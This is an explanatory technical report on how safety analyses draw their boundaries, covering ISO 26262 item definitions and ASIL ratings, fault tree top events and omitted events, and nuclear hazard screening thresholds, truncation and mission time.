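Becker and colleagues rate one event in which the lane centering system steers too little at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, and the car leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle. The car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver is supposed to be watching the road and isn't. They rate severity S3 because someone could die, exposure E4 because cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions, and controllability C3. The ratings add up to 10, so the event is ASIL D.

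Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, not how likely the electronics are to fail. If the same crash could happen only in an E2 situation, the sum would be 8 and the level would drop to B, although the crash would be just as deadly. An STPA analyst would make no such reduction, because STPA assumes the worst environment. ISO 26262 comes a little closer to the worst case when engineers assign a level to the whole hazard, because they must use the highest level from all the situations they considered.

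That highest level depends on which situations they list. As in STPA, somebody has to think of each relevant condition. Becker and colleagues built 48 situations from four variables: speed, type of road, whether the driver is manoeuvring and whether pedestrians are present. They left out weather, so a curve on an icy road has no rating of its own.

The boundary can also affect a hazard's rating. Becker and colleagues note that unintended sideways motion may get a lower rating as a hazard of the brakes than as a hazard of the steering. Engineers assume that the driver can still steer to correct the motion when the item is the brakes, but only that the brakes can stop the car when the item is the steering. Each assumption is reasonable for a single fault, but a power failure that disabled both systems would undermine both ratings.

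### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems and their interactions. It therefore excludes fire, electric shock, toxicity and similar dangers unless such a malfunction directly causes them. It also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing has gone wrong.

The second exclusion matters for a car that relies on cameras. Suppose worn paint leads a lane centering system to follow the wrong line. If the camera, processor and software all work as specified, nothing has malfunctioned, so the hazard is outside ISO 26262. Becker and colleagues accept this limit and call for additional analysis of such cases.

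ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers part of the gap. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes it as a framework for avoiding unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, such as a sensor that is not good enough for the conditions. The standard applies to automated driving and emergency intervention functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms.

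Nolte and Maurer compare the item definition with its ISO 21448 counterpart, the "Specification and Design" document. The two overlap heavily, since both cover behaviour, interfaces, architecture and operating scenarios. ISO 21448 also requires engineers to set performance targets for parts such as sensors, describe the technical design in more detail, and define an initial operational design domain. This domain is the set of conditions in which the automated system is meant to work. A team using both standards would therefore have to specify how well the camera must perform and in which conditions, and could then treat worn paint as a cause of harm.

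Simple functions may still fall between the two standards. The rental cars' anti-theft device worked as its designers intended, so ISO 26262 would not cover the stranding. ISO 21448 does not obviously cover it either, because the device did not drive the car or depend on complex sensors. ISO 26262 also excludes fires and toxic substances not caused by an electronic malfunction, though ISO notes that other specialized standards can complement it.

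### Parts developed for an unknown vehicle

A supplier may design a radar or a microcontroller before any manufacturer has chosen it for a car, so there is no item definition to work from. The standard covers this case with the "safety element out of context". *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a Microchip manual, defines this as a safety-related element developed without a specific item in view. The supplier assumes a plausible context for the part and records it as assumptions of use. Whoever later puts the part into an item has to verify those assumptions.

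Lindland shows what this involves for a team buying a radar for an emergency braking system. The team compares the conditions the supplier developed the radar for with those in its own car. It checks that the radar provides the functions and fault codes the system needs, and that the radar's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe, meets the item's safety requirements. The team also checks that its controller can test the connection and reset the radar if it stops responding. A supplier might have assumed that every customer's controller would do this. If one does not, a radar that fully meets its specification could still leave the car without working sensors.

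This reverses the usual order, because the supplier describes the environment first and the real one comes later. It lets one part serve many cars and makes the supplier state expectations that might otherwise have gone unwritten. However, the customer can check only the assumptions the supplier wrote down. If the supplier never considered that two radars might interfere with each other, the customer will have no assumption about interference to check.

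### What the standard leaves to judgement

ISO 26262 lists what engineers must consider when they define the boundary, but gives no test for whether a particular part belongs inside it. Steimle and colleagues point out that a vehicle manufacturer might treat the complete vehicle as the item and its adaptive cruise control as one system within it, while for the supplier, the cruise control could be the item. They conclude that the classification depends on the developer and has no general answer.

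There is a practical case for leaving the choice open, since manufacturers and suppliers have to use the same standard. But engineers still need some rule for drawing the boundary and may borrow one from elsewhere. In Lindland's braking example, the brake and steering modules are outside the boundary because another team designs them, while the controller is inside because the team writes its software. This rule is close to STPA's advice to include what the designers can control, but it is not among the requirements for an item definition.

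Lindland also complains that companies often treat the item definition as a superficial exercise in technical writing. The hazard analysis is then likely to be superficial too, yet the company can argue that it has met every requirement, even if it chose the boundary poorly.

Engineers have similar freedom when a car comes in several versions. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that they may group versions with common requirements under one item definition and do the later work on only a few representatives. The paper then considers how to choose these representatives. A poor choice could leave out a version whose weight or brakes make a hazard worse.

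Nolte and Maurer identify a gap earlier in the process. The item definition includes requirements from laws and standards, but stakeholders' other needs are not central to it. They think this was understandable while the main stakeholder was the customer, whom carmakers knew well. A self-driving car affects many more people, above all the general public. An ISO 26262 team starts with a vehicle function that somebody has already chosen, whereas an STPA analyst starts with the stakeholders' losses.

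Defining the item by its function narrows it to a manageable group of parts for lane centering, but helps much less when that function is the whole task of driving. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* treats the entire automated vehicle as the item and warns that the number of requirements explodes and may even become infinite, because the vehicle must handle so many roads, weather conditions, animals and other drivers.

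### The next edition and AI

ISO has marked Part 3 for revision, but the 2018 edition was still the baseline when *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* appeared in August 2026. Engineers therefore still write item definitions to the 2018 requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so engineers still need an item definition. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), the specification defines an AI system as an "item or element" that uses one or more AI models. The AI system may therefore be the whole item or only part of it.

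When an AI system is only part of the item, engineers have to draw a second boundary inside the item's boundary. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) does this for an AI system that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. ISO 26262 still covers the full item, its non-AI elements, and any AI components that are not models. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and its models. Engineers then allocate safety requirements from the item to the AI system.

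Engineers also have to describe the AI system's inputs in more detail than an ordinary interface specification might contain. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving AI safety requirements from sources that include a definition of the input space (the range of inputs the system should handle) and any functional insufficiencies that come to light during operation. For a lane detection model, engineers would have to specify the kinds of road, light and lane marking that the images may show, not just that the input is a camera image.

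An item definition also assumes that engineers can describe the function before the car is on the road. *What's Really Different with AI?* treats systems that keep learning without supervision while they operate as an additional category of challenge. Such a system's behaviour could diverge from the item definition after the engineers have finished the hazard analysis.

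## How is a fault tree bounded, and what does a narrow boundary do to its result?

An analyst building a fault tree starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The tree leaves out anything that cannot contribute to that event, however dangerous it may be in other ways. The choice of top event therefore limits what the analysis covers, much as the item definition does in ISO 26262 and the list of losses does in STPA.

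A few words in the top event can greatly change the scope. *Interim Reliability Evaluation Program Browns Ferry Team Fault Tree Guide* (Stewart, 1981) gives a nuclear plant example. If the top event is too little coolant reaching the core while the reactor is producing heat, the analyst must examine every system that delivers coolant. If it is too little emergency coolant after the normal flow has stopped, the tree covers only the emergency systems. In both cases the analyst ignores faults that only start the emergency pumps unnecessarily, because that is a different unwanted event.

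In a probabilistic risk assessment, the top event also has to match the accident sequence in the event tree. Stewart's main example is a system that injects water into a reactor at high pressure. Its top event includes the conditions that make the water necessary: a relief valve stuck open and the loss of the usual way of removing heat.

Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event can be too general, which makes the analysis unmanageable, or too specific, which gives too narrow a view of the system. Analysts of the Minuteman missile needed only three fault trees, including one for accidental ignition of the motor, to survey the whole system. But Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts define the top event wrongly "a surprising number of times", sometimes because they never checked it with the person who makes the decision. For a crewed launch, loss of the vehicle, loss of the crew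 and loss of the mission would probably need different trees.

A fault tree includes only faults that contribute to its top event, and only those the analyst considers credible. The tree can therefore omit a relevant cause.

### A small tree

Vesely and colleagues illustrate the method with five linked units. Unit A sends a signal to B and C, which both pass it to D. D needs a signal from only one of them, and passes it to E. The units could be valves, electronic modules or managers in a company.

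The top event is that E receives no signal. Gates show how the events below combine to produce the event above. Any one of the lower events is enough at an OR gate, but all of them must occur at an AND gate.

- E receives no signal because D gives no output. **OR:**
  - D receives a signal but does not pass it on.
  - D receives no signal. **AND:**
    - B gives no output. **OR:**
      - B receives a signal but does not pass it on.
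      - A gives no output (transfer to the branch below).
    - C gives no output. **OR:**
      - C receives a signal but does not pass it on.
      - A gives no output (transfer to the branch below).
- Transferred branch: A gives no output. **OR:**
  - A receives a signal but does not pass it on.
  - A receives no signal (undeveloped).

The analyst moves down the tree one immediate cause at a time, because jumping straight from "no signal to E" to "no input to D" would miss the possibility that D itself had failed.

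The tree can be written as an equation. Let T be the top event, A, B, C and D the internal failures of those units, and I the absence of a signal to A. With a plus sign for "or" and multiplication for "and":

T = D + (B + A + I)(C + A + I) = D + A + I + BC

B and C back each other up, but only against their own failures. If the five basic events were independent and each had a probability of 10⁻³, B and C would both fail with a probability of 10⁻⁶. Any one of the other three events would stop the signal by itself, and the probability of at least one of them occurring would be about 3 × 10⁻³.

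The external boundary of this tree runs just upstream of A. A diamond marks an event that the analyst has not developed, either because its consequences are too small to matter or because information is lacking. Stewart adds a third reason, that the analyst wants to postpone the work. In IEC's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2006), the international standard, an undeveloped event can also be one that another analysis covers, as with bought-in commercial products. A reader therefore cannot tell from the diamond alone why the analyst left an event undeveloped.

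Vesely and colleagues also leave out the wires or pipes between the units, an omission the diagram does not show. They say this amounts to giving the wires or pipes a failure probability of zero.

A transfer, drawn as a triangle, shows that a branch continues elsewhere. Here it avoids drawing the failures of A twice, but it can also mark where another team's analysis joins the tree. In a reactor, for example, the analysts of a water spray system can leave a place for the analysis of the control system that starts it. Vesely and colleagues advise against splitting a control system between analyses, because interface problems often occur there. One team should supply the whole control analysis, and all teams should use the same fault definitions so that their trees fit together.

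Feedback between systems makes their fault trees harder to join, because a fault tree cannot contain a loop. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of the Space Shuttle, whose orbiter sends control signals to the main engine and receives feedback from it. If the engine's tree included the loss of the orbiter's signal and traced it to missing engine feedback, the engine's failure would be among its own causes. They cut the loop by tracing the lost signal only to the orbiter's internal failures. This makes the tree solvable, but it no longer represents the continuing exchange between the two systems, which an STPA control structure would keep.

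### Faults that come from outside a component

When a fault might lie in a single component, the analyst looks for causes under three headings:

- A **primary fault** occurs in conditions the component should withstand. A pressure tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a defective weld.
- A **secondary fault** occurs in conditions beyond those limits. The same tank bursts because the pressure rises above its rating.
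- A **command fault** occurs when a component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. An arming device in a warhead closes too soon because another device sends it a false signal.

Secondary faults bring the environment into the analysis, since the analyst has to ask what could push the component past its limits. Command faults bring in whatever controls the component, including people. Vesely and colleagues describe a drawbridge that suddenly rises a few feet because its attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. They count the attendant as part of the system, because the machinery worked as it should and an analyst who looked only for broken parts would find nothing.

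Stewart gives a procedure for finding secondary faults that could disable several components at once. The analyst records the room each component is in, then considers whether a condition such as fire, flood or dust could occur there and make the component fail. In an illustration with invented figures, the probability of dust in Room 211 is 10⁻³ and the probability that dust disables a certain relay is 10⁻², giving a product of 10⁻⁵. That is high enough for the analyst to add "dust in Room 211" to the tree. If the same event also appears in the tree for a backup system, dust in that room could disable both systems. Stewart also has a code for redundant components that are simply close together and so exposed to many unknown events. That code would cover the two hydraulic lines in one bay, which an STPA control structure does not show.

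Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend the three headings as a checklist because many analysts have left out a whole category through "shortcut thinking". Yet one of their ground rules is not to model conditions outside the design limits unless there is a special justification. An analyst who followed it would drop most secondary faults. They also give the example of an O-ring, a rubber seal, that fails only below a critical temperature. If that temperature were outside the design range, the ground rule would normally exclude the failure. They do tell analysts to check whether each ground rule suits the problem, and this one needs particular care because the weather can go outside the design limits.

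### How omitted events come to dominate

Vesely and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how a narrow boundary can distort a result. Suppose the events inside the boundary have probabilities of about 10⁻³, and the analyst has left out events with probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. If there is one event of each kind, and either causes the top event, the analyst calculates 10⁻³ when the true figure is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, an error of about 9% that hardly matters.

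The engineers then install a second copy of the equipment inside the boundary, so that both copies have to fail. If the failures are independent, their joint probability is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The second copy gives no protection against the omitted event, which still has a probability of 10⁻⁴.

| Design | Calculated from events inside the boundary | Omitted event | Approximate true total |
|---|---|---|---|
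| One copy | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Two copies | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three copies | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

The second copy makes the system about eleven times safer, but the calculated improvement is a thousandfold. The system therefore appears about a hundred times safer than it is. A third copy would cut the calculated figure by another factor of a thousand and leave the true figure almost unchanged.

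The boundary is the same in every row. It was good enough for the original design and became misleading only when the engineers improved the equipment inside it. An analyst therefore has to reconsider the omitted events after each improvement, even if nothing outside the boundary has changed.

The same applies to some of the shortcuts that Stamatelatos and colleagues allow. They advise against modelling faults in the wiring and pipes between components, because major components usually fail far more often. But they bring those faults back when nothing else in the tree is much more likely, and adding redundancy can create exactly that situation. They also let the analyst stop developing one input to an OR gate when another is far more probable. That decision could be sound for a single pump and wrong for a pair. (Some fields set fixed numerical thresholds for leaving events out.)

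The figure of 10⁻⁶ also depends on the two copies failing independently. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate the effect of shared causes with three redundant components that each fail with a probability of 10⁻³. If the failures were independent, all three would fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a shared manufacturing flaw, the probability is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times higher. Even if one failure in a thousand had a shared cause, the probability would be 10⁻⁶. The 1% assumption would raise the figure for the two copies in the table from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁵.

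Analysts can guard against this error by adding up the failure probabilities of all the listed components, as though any single failure would disable the system. Vesely and colleagues call this a parts count. For two redundant amplifiers, it gives 2 × 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁶. This estimate is very pessimistic, but it remains an upper bound even if one cause disables both amplifiers. It doesn't account for components missing from the list.

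### Five minutes of maintenance

An analyst can also leave out something as ordinary as routine maintenance. Vesely and colleagues imagine a system with a hardware unavailability of 10⁻⁶ per month. Technicians shut it down for five minutes every month to check it. Five minutes is one-twelfth of an hour, and a month has about 720 hours, so the total unavailability is:

10⁻⁶ + (1/12)/720 ≈ 10⁻⁶ + 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴

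The checks make the system unavailable more than a hundred times as often as hardware failures do. An analysis limited to hardware failures would miss almost all of the unavailability.

Vesely and colleagues remark that the best maintenance policy here may be none at all. The calculation doesn't fully support this, since the hardware might fail more often if nobody checked it. The calculation also assumes that the system is as likely to be needed during the check as at any other time. Stewart points out that operators test some nuclear equipment while the reactor is shut down, when the outage adds little risk. Testing it while the reactor is running can temporarily leave a system without its backup. Stewart therefore has the analyst enter the outage in the tree as a fault, although nothing has broken. Mistakes made during the work, such as leaving a valve closed, need separate entries.

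### What a very small result means

Vesely and colleagues have seen analysts calculate failure probabilities of 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁸, which they call absurd. Such a result means that the system will almost certainly not fail in the ways the analyst considered, and that any failure is far more likely to have another cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues call results of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious" and note that the chance of a meteoroid or other catastrophe destroying the Earth is of about that order.

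Small figures are useful for comparing designs with the same omissions only while the events inside the boundary dominate. If omitted events add 10⁻⁴ to each of two designs, their totals are almost equal even if the calculated figures are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. The comparison could even favour the worse design if its extra equipment made an omitted event more likely.

Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest several checks for a finished tree. Some test its logic, for example whether each listed combination of faults would really cause the top event. Others test whether its probabilities are reasonable given past experience, failure data and similar assessments. The most direct test of the boundary is to look up past failures and ask why any are missing from the tree, although a new kind of system has few to look up.

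IEC suggests comparing the tree with a separate FMEA. Any single failure that causes the top event in one analysis should also appear in the other, and the comparison is more valuable when the analysts have worked independently. But if both teams were given the same system boundary, they could both omit the same thing and still agree completely.

### Current standards

The 2006 edition is still in force, and IEC gives it a stability date of 2029. It lists environmental stress, operator mistakes and software faults among the factors a tree can include, so an analyst following it need not limit the tree to hardware failures.

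IEC's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2023), a draft third edition, is more explicit that the analyst decides where a tree ends. It defines a primary event, one at the bottom of the tree, as an event that the analyst "has chosen for some reason not to develop any further". It also covers dynamic fault trees, in which events can depend on timing and on things outside the tree, such as the weather, spare parts or the availability of a repair team. For example, if two machines break down and there is only one repair team, the second machine has to wait. A tree that treated the two repairs as independent would leave out this delay.

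The draft has not yet replaced the 2006 edition. A decision to drop the project for the European version, CENELEC's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2023), took effect in February 2026. In July, the British standards body BSI released a new document under the same number, *BS EN IEC 61025 Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2026), which suggests that work on a revision has resumed.

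## What numerical rules allow an event to be left out?

Nuclear engineers have some of the most explicit written rules for leaving things out of a safety analysis. Most are probability limits, which let an analyst drop an event that is rarer than a stated figure or that adds less than a stated amount to the total risk.

Reactor analysts use "hazard" differently from STPA. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) uses the term for a category of challenges to the plant, such as earthquakes, fires or high winds. A storm is therefore a hazard in this guide, although STPA would treat it as part of the environment. The plant boundary determines whether a hazard counts as internal or external.

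### Screening external hazards

Analysts begin with a long list of natural and human-caused hazards and remove those that matter too little at their site. They judge this mainly by core damage frequency, which is how often per year they expect an accident to overheat the reactor core and severely damage its fuel. NRC recognizes three grounds for removing a hazard:

- **Review criteria.** The hazard meets the criteria in the Standard Review Plan, NRC's manual for reviewing safety reports, in its 1975 version or a later one.
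- **Rare and survivable.** A conservative analysis shows that the design-basis hazard, the level of severity the designers planned for, has a mean frequency below 10⁻⁵ per year (once in 100,000 years). The chance of core damage if it occurs must also be below one in ten.
- **Low core damage frequency.** A conservative analysis shows that the hazard causes core damage less than 10⁻⁶ times per year (once in a million years).

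The two numerical tests are consistent, since 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a survey of practice in several countries, reports the same three criteria from the 2013 version of a joint standard by two professional bodies, ASME and ANS. ANS announced a newer edition in *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard for level 1/large early release*, but Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues still used the older figures in *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV Nuclear Power Plants* (July 2026).

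Analysts can remove some hazards without calculating anything. According to the survey, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance allows them to drop a hazard that cannot occur close enough to affect the plant, such as a tsunami at a site far inland. They may also drop one that develops slowly enough for staff to deal with it, or one that another hazard on the list already covers. NRC expects analysts to walk around the site and its buildings to confirm the assumptions behind these decisions.

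The Nuclear Energy Agency found in its survey that many documents give a threshold without explaining it. For example, one IAEA criterion lets analysts drop a set of linked hazards that adds less than 10% to the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material, but according to the survey, the 10% has no stated technical basis. Fiely and colleagues infer, plausibly, that 10⁻⁶ represents 1% of 10⁻⁴ per year, the highest total core damage frequency at which plants can still use certain risk-based rules.

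The limit also applies to each hazard separately. Twenty hazards that each caused core damage slightly less than 10⁻⁶ times per year would together cause it almost 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per year. For fires inside the plant, NRC guards against this by requiring analysts who drop a compartment on numerical grounds to still add its contribution to the plant's total fire risk.

### The same meteorite at two reactors

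The NRC tightens the core damage limit for new designs with much lower risk because, as the Fault Tree Handbook's calculation shows, omitted events start to dominate the total risk when engineers improve what is inside the boundary. For example, internal events at Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor cause core damage about 4 × 10⁻⁷ times per year. A hazard that barely passed the 10⁻⁶ test could contribute more than twice as much as all those events combined.

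Fiely and colleagues take the adjusted limit to be 10⁻⁸ per year for a plant whose internal events contribute about 10⁻⁶. They then estimate how often a meteorite would devastate a given site. For objects 100 to 200 metres across, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Such objects hit the Earth about 3.34 × 10⁻⁴ times per year.
2. A simulation gives winds of at least 100 miles per hour within 50 km of the impact. The calculation treats every plant inside that radius as devastated.
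3. A circle of that radius covers about 7,850 km², or 1.54 × 10⁻⁵ of the Earth's surface.
4. The frequency at one site is therefore 3.34 × 10⁻⁴ × 1.54 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

The results for all 17 size classes add up to more than 6 × 10⁻⁸ per year. If every such strike damages the core, the hazard fails the one-in-ten condition at any plant. At an older plant it still passes the 10⁻⁶ test easily, so the analyst can drop it. At the new plant its frequency is about six times the limit, so it stays in the analysis unless more detailed work lowers the figure. That may well happen, because these plants can probably withstand winds above 100 miles per hour.

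How analysts divide a hazard can affect whether they leave parts of it out. Only one size class, objects 25 to 50 metres across, exceeds 10⁻⁸ by itself. An analyst who tested each class separately could drop the other 16, although together they contribute about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. Fiely and colleagues avoid this by testing the total.

They work for Westinghouse and argue that such calculations take a lot of effort without making anyone safer. One of their proposals would set the limit at 1% of the risk from all hazards, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the AP1000. Their own meteorite estimate is about three times that limit, so meteorites still could not be left out. They also suggest dropping events that would destroy any plant however well it was built, because analysing them could not improve the design. This resembles STPA's advice to concentrate on what designers can change. However, an estimate of total risk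 can also help people decide whether to build the plant.

Their last proposal is to drop events that would devastate a continent or the whole planet, because a reactor accident would add little to the harm. This argument is reasonable for a meteorite more than 1.5 km across, but much weaker for the 25 to 50 metre objects that make up about half of the total, because people beyond the blast would survive the impact and could still be exposed to a radioactive release.

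### Estimating events that nobody has observed

To screen a hazard by its rarity, analysts need a defensible estimate of its frequency. For the rarest events, they have few or no observations to work from. Fiely and colleagues show the difficulty with solar flares, which can induce currents in power lines and cut a plant off from the grid. A flare stronger than any on record might also damage the plant's electronic controls. Astronomers have seen none in about 400 years of observation, so the calculation uses a standard statistical estimate for sparse data:

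(number of events + 0.5) / years of observation = 0.5 / 400 = 1.25 × 10⁻³ per year

If a record contains no events, the estimated frequency depends entirely on the record's length. An empty 4,000-year record would give a frequency one-tenth of that from an empty 400-year record, even if the Sun had behaved the same way throughout.

Fiely and colleagues multiply this frequency by a 10⁻⁶ chance of core damage to get 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per year, well under the new limit. But they use the same 10⁻⁶ for a weaker flare that cuts off the power and leaves the controls working. If losing the controls as well raised the chance of core damage to 10⁻⁴, the strongest flares alone would contribute 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per year, more than ten times the limit. Even at 10⁻⁶, the weaker flares, which occur about 2 × 10⁻² times per year, contribute around 2 × 10⁻⁸ per year.

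The choice of average can also matter. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that almost none of the screening guidance it reviewed took uncertainty into account, and warned that the median, mean and upper bound of an uncertain frequency can differ greatly. Suppose analysts think the core damage frequency from some hazard is probably around 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, but could easily be ten times higher or lower. If they use a lognormal distribution, as is common, with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a 95th percentile of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the mean is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The hazard would then pass the 10⁻⁶ test if they used the median but not if they used the mean. NRC specifies the mean for the frequency of the design-basis hazard, so analysts cannot choose whichever average is most convenient.

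An estimated frequency can also be badly wrong. The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi to a combination of external hazards far beyond what the operator and the regulator had expected. Lowering a screening limit would not reliably keep a hazard in the analysis if its estimated frequency was far too low. The survey suggests supplementing statistics with physical limits, such as the most rain the atmosphere could produce, but it found little information on what those limits are.

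Evidence on how much external hazards contribute to a nuclear plant's risk is mixed. According to a research report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, designing plants to withstand hazards with frequencies down to 10⁻⁴ per year has historically kept external hazards from dominating their risk. The Nuclear Energy Agency observes that external hazards have begun to account for a larger share of the risk as engineers have reduced the risk from internal failures. These findings can both be true, and the growing share is a good reason to keep adjusting the limits.

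### Truncation

Even after screening, a reactor model contains an enormous number of possible accident sequences, most of them extremely unlikely. To keep the calculation manageable, the software truncates the model, dropping any combination of failures whose frequency is below a chosen cut-off. Many small omissions can still add up. For example, ten thousand combinations at 10⁻¹⁰ per year each would contribute 10⁻⁶ per year.

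NRC therefore requires a cut-off low enough that the total stays stable when the analyst lowers it further. A common working rule is to lower the cut-off tenfold at a time until the total changes by less than about 5%. Here is an invented example:

| Cut-off (per year) | Core damage frequency (per year) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 8% |
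| 10⁻¹¹ | 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8% |

The 8% change is too large, so the analyst lowers the cut-off again. The next change is (1.11 − 1.08) / 1.08 = 2.8%, and the analyst can stop. The remaining combinations probably add little because the changes are shrinking, but this is not proof.

A cut-off that gives a stable total may be too high for another purpose. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events Handbook* (2010) has reviewers check that the cut-off suits the application. Suppose a combination with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻¹² per year includes a pump failure with a probability of 10⁻³. The software drops the combination at a cut-off of 10⁻¹¹ per year. If the pump is already broken, the combination's frequency rises to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per year, which is 500 times the cut-off. An analyst studying the broken pump has to solve the full model again, because the shortened list omits the combination.

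The convergence test also covers only what is in the model, so lowering the cut-off to zero would not add anything the model omits. The 2010 handbook lists omissions from NRC's standard plant models, including valves that open or close spuriously and shared causes that disable several different systems.

Analysts may leave a cause out because they have too little data on it, even when they know it can happen. In 1998, the packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah plant, although using two types of pump is meant to avoid shared failures. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) recommends against modelling such failures explicitly, because the limited data would make the results very uncertain, and recommends treating the possible underestimate as an uncertainty instead. This is defensible because it avoids inventing a number, but the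 calculated total will be too low if the shared failure matters.

### The 24-hour mission time

A reactor model also has a time boundary, called the mission time. This is how long equipment must keep working after an accident begins for the analyst to count it as successful, usually 24 hours.

The length of time an analysis covers can greatly affect the result. Suppose a diesel generator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in each hour of running. Its chance of failing at some point is about 2.4% over 24 hours and 7% over 72 hours. If a plant has two such generators and they fail independently, the chance of both failing is more than eight times as high over 72 hours as over 24.

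The NRC lets analysts use a shorter time for equipment that the plant does not need for the whole 24 hours. For example, operators might shut down a pump early because another system has taken over. The analyst then has to check that the emergency procedures provide for this switch.

After an earthquake or a severe storm, a plant may need its emergency equipment for much longer than a day. Analysts still usually consider only the first 24 hours, provided that the plant has reached a safe and stable state by then, so they need to look further ahead if conditions are still getting worse. But even a stable plant may depend on generators that must run for several more days, and the standard calculation leaves out any failures after the first day. That omission is hard to justify when the disaster also delays repairs and fuel deliveries.

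Some models err in the other direction by assuming that any generator that fails does so at the start of the accident. But a generator that runs for 20 hours before failing gives staff those 20 hours to restore power from the grid. NRC's models correct for this by accounting for when generators fail. Some plant operators shorten the mission time instead. NRC warns analysts not to do both, because that would count the same benefit twice.

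### Features, events and processes

An underground repository for nuclear waste has to work for far longer than a reactor, and slow changes can matter as much as sudden accidents. Analysts therefore catalogue features of the site (such as a geological fault), events (such as an earthquake) and gradual processes (such as corrosion), and decide whether to include each one in the model.

Part 63 of the US federal nuclear regulations covers Yucca Mountain, the proposed repository in Nevada. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), the Department of Energy, which carries out the analysis, "shall not include" anything with an estimated chance of less than one in 100 million per year. FindLaw (2025) shows this limit unchanged in January 2025. Unlike the reactor rules, which allow analysts to leave out a rare hazard, this rule requires them to do so. *NRC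 Requirements for Performance Assessment* expresses the same limit as one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. Over a million years, an event at that limit would have about a 1% chance of occurring.

The repository limit applies to the probability of the event itself, whatever its consequences, while the 10⁻⁸ limit for new reactors applies to the frequency of core damage, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

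The department may also leave out something more likely if including it would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. For some required calculations, including the one on groundwater, it must also exclude "unlikely" events, which have between a one in 100,000 and a one in 100 million chance of occurring per year. NRC set the probability for this class in *Specification of a Probability for Unlikely Features, Events and Processes* (2002).

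For the period after 10,000 years, the department must consider a volcanic eruption that cuts directly through the repository if it is likely enough to pass the probability limit. It may leave out eruptions that miss the repository. It must also consider earthquakes, climate change and general corrosion of the engineered barriers.

Naming these subjects guards against a weakness in the 10,000-year test, which could exclude a slow process that has little effect in the first 10,000 years but a large one later. For the later period, the department keeps what it has already included and adds the named subjects, so general corrosion has to be in the analysis even if it does little damage early on. The test could still exclude a slow process that nobody named, and the department would then leave it out of the later analysis too.

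The regulation supplies the numbers for climate change. Analysts can represent the later climate by a constant rate of water seeping down through the rock, drawn from a lognormal distribution with a mean of 41 mm per year and limited to between 10 and 100 mm per year. The department therefore doesn't have to defend a climate forecast covering hundreds of thousands of years. But if the regulator's range is wrong, every analysis that uses it will contain the same error.

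### How complete is the catalogue?

A probability limit is useful only for events that somebody has thought of. The main protection against missing an event is a catalogue that many people have contributed to. Waste agencies in different countries have pooled their lists of features, events and processes through the Nuclear Energy Agency, so a new project can check its own list against theirs. US analysts must also give a technical basis for including or excluding each item, which lets outsiders challenge a bad decision about anything on the list.

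Nobody can prove that such a catalogue is complete. Comparing two lists reveals items that appear on only one of them, but not items missing from both. Agreement between lists is also weaker evidence of completeness if they share an origin, as some reactor hazard lists do. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that the IAEA refers analysts to several existing lists. They include one from the US Electric Power Research Institute, whose current version is largely based on the ASME/ANS standard.

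NRC's *Modeling Plant and System Response*, a lecture for risk analysts, advises them to search actively for what could contribute to rare accidents and to use earlier studies as guidance, but warns against using them as templates. Analysts who work through the plant or site themselves before consulting the catalogue are more likely to find something its contributors missed.

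## How does FMEA mark boundaries and interfaces?

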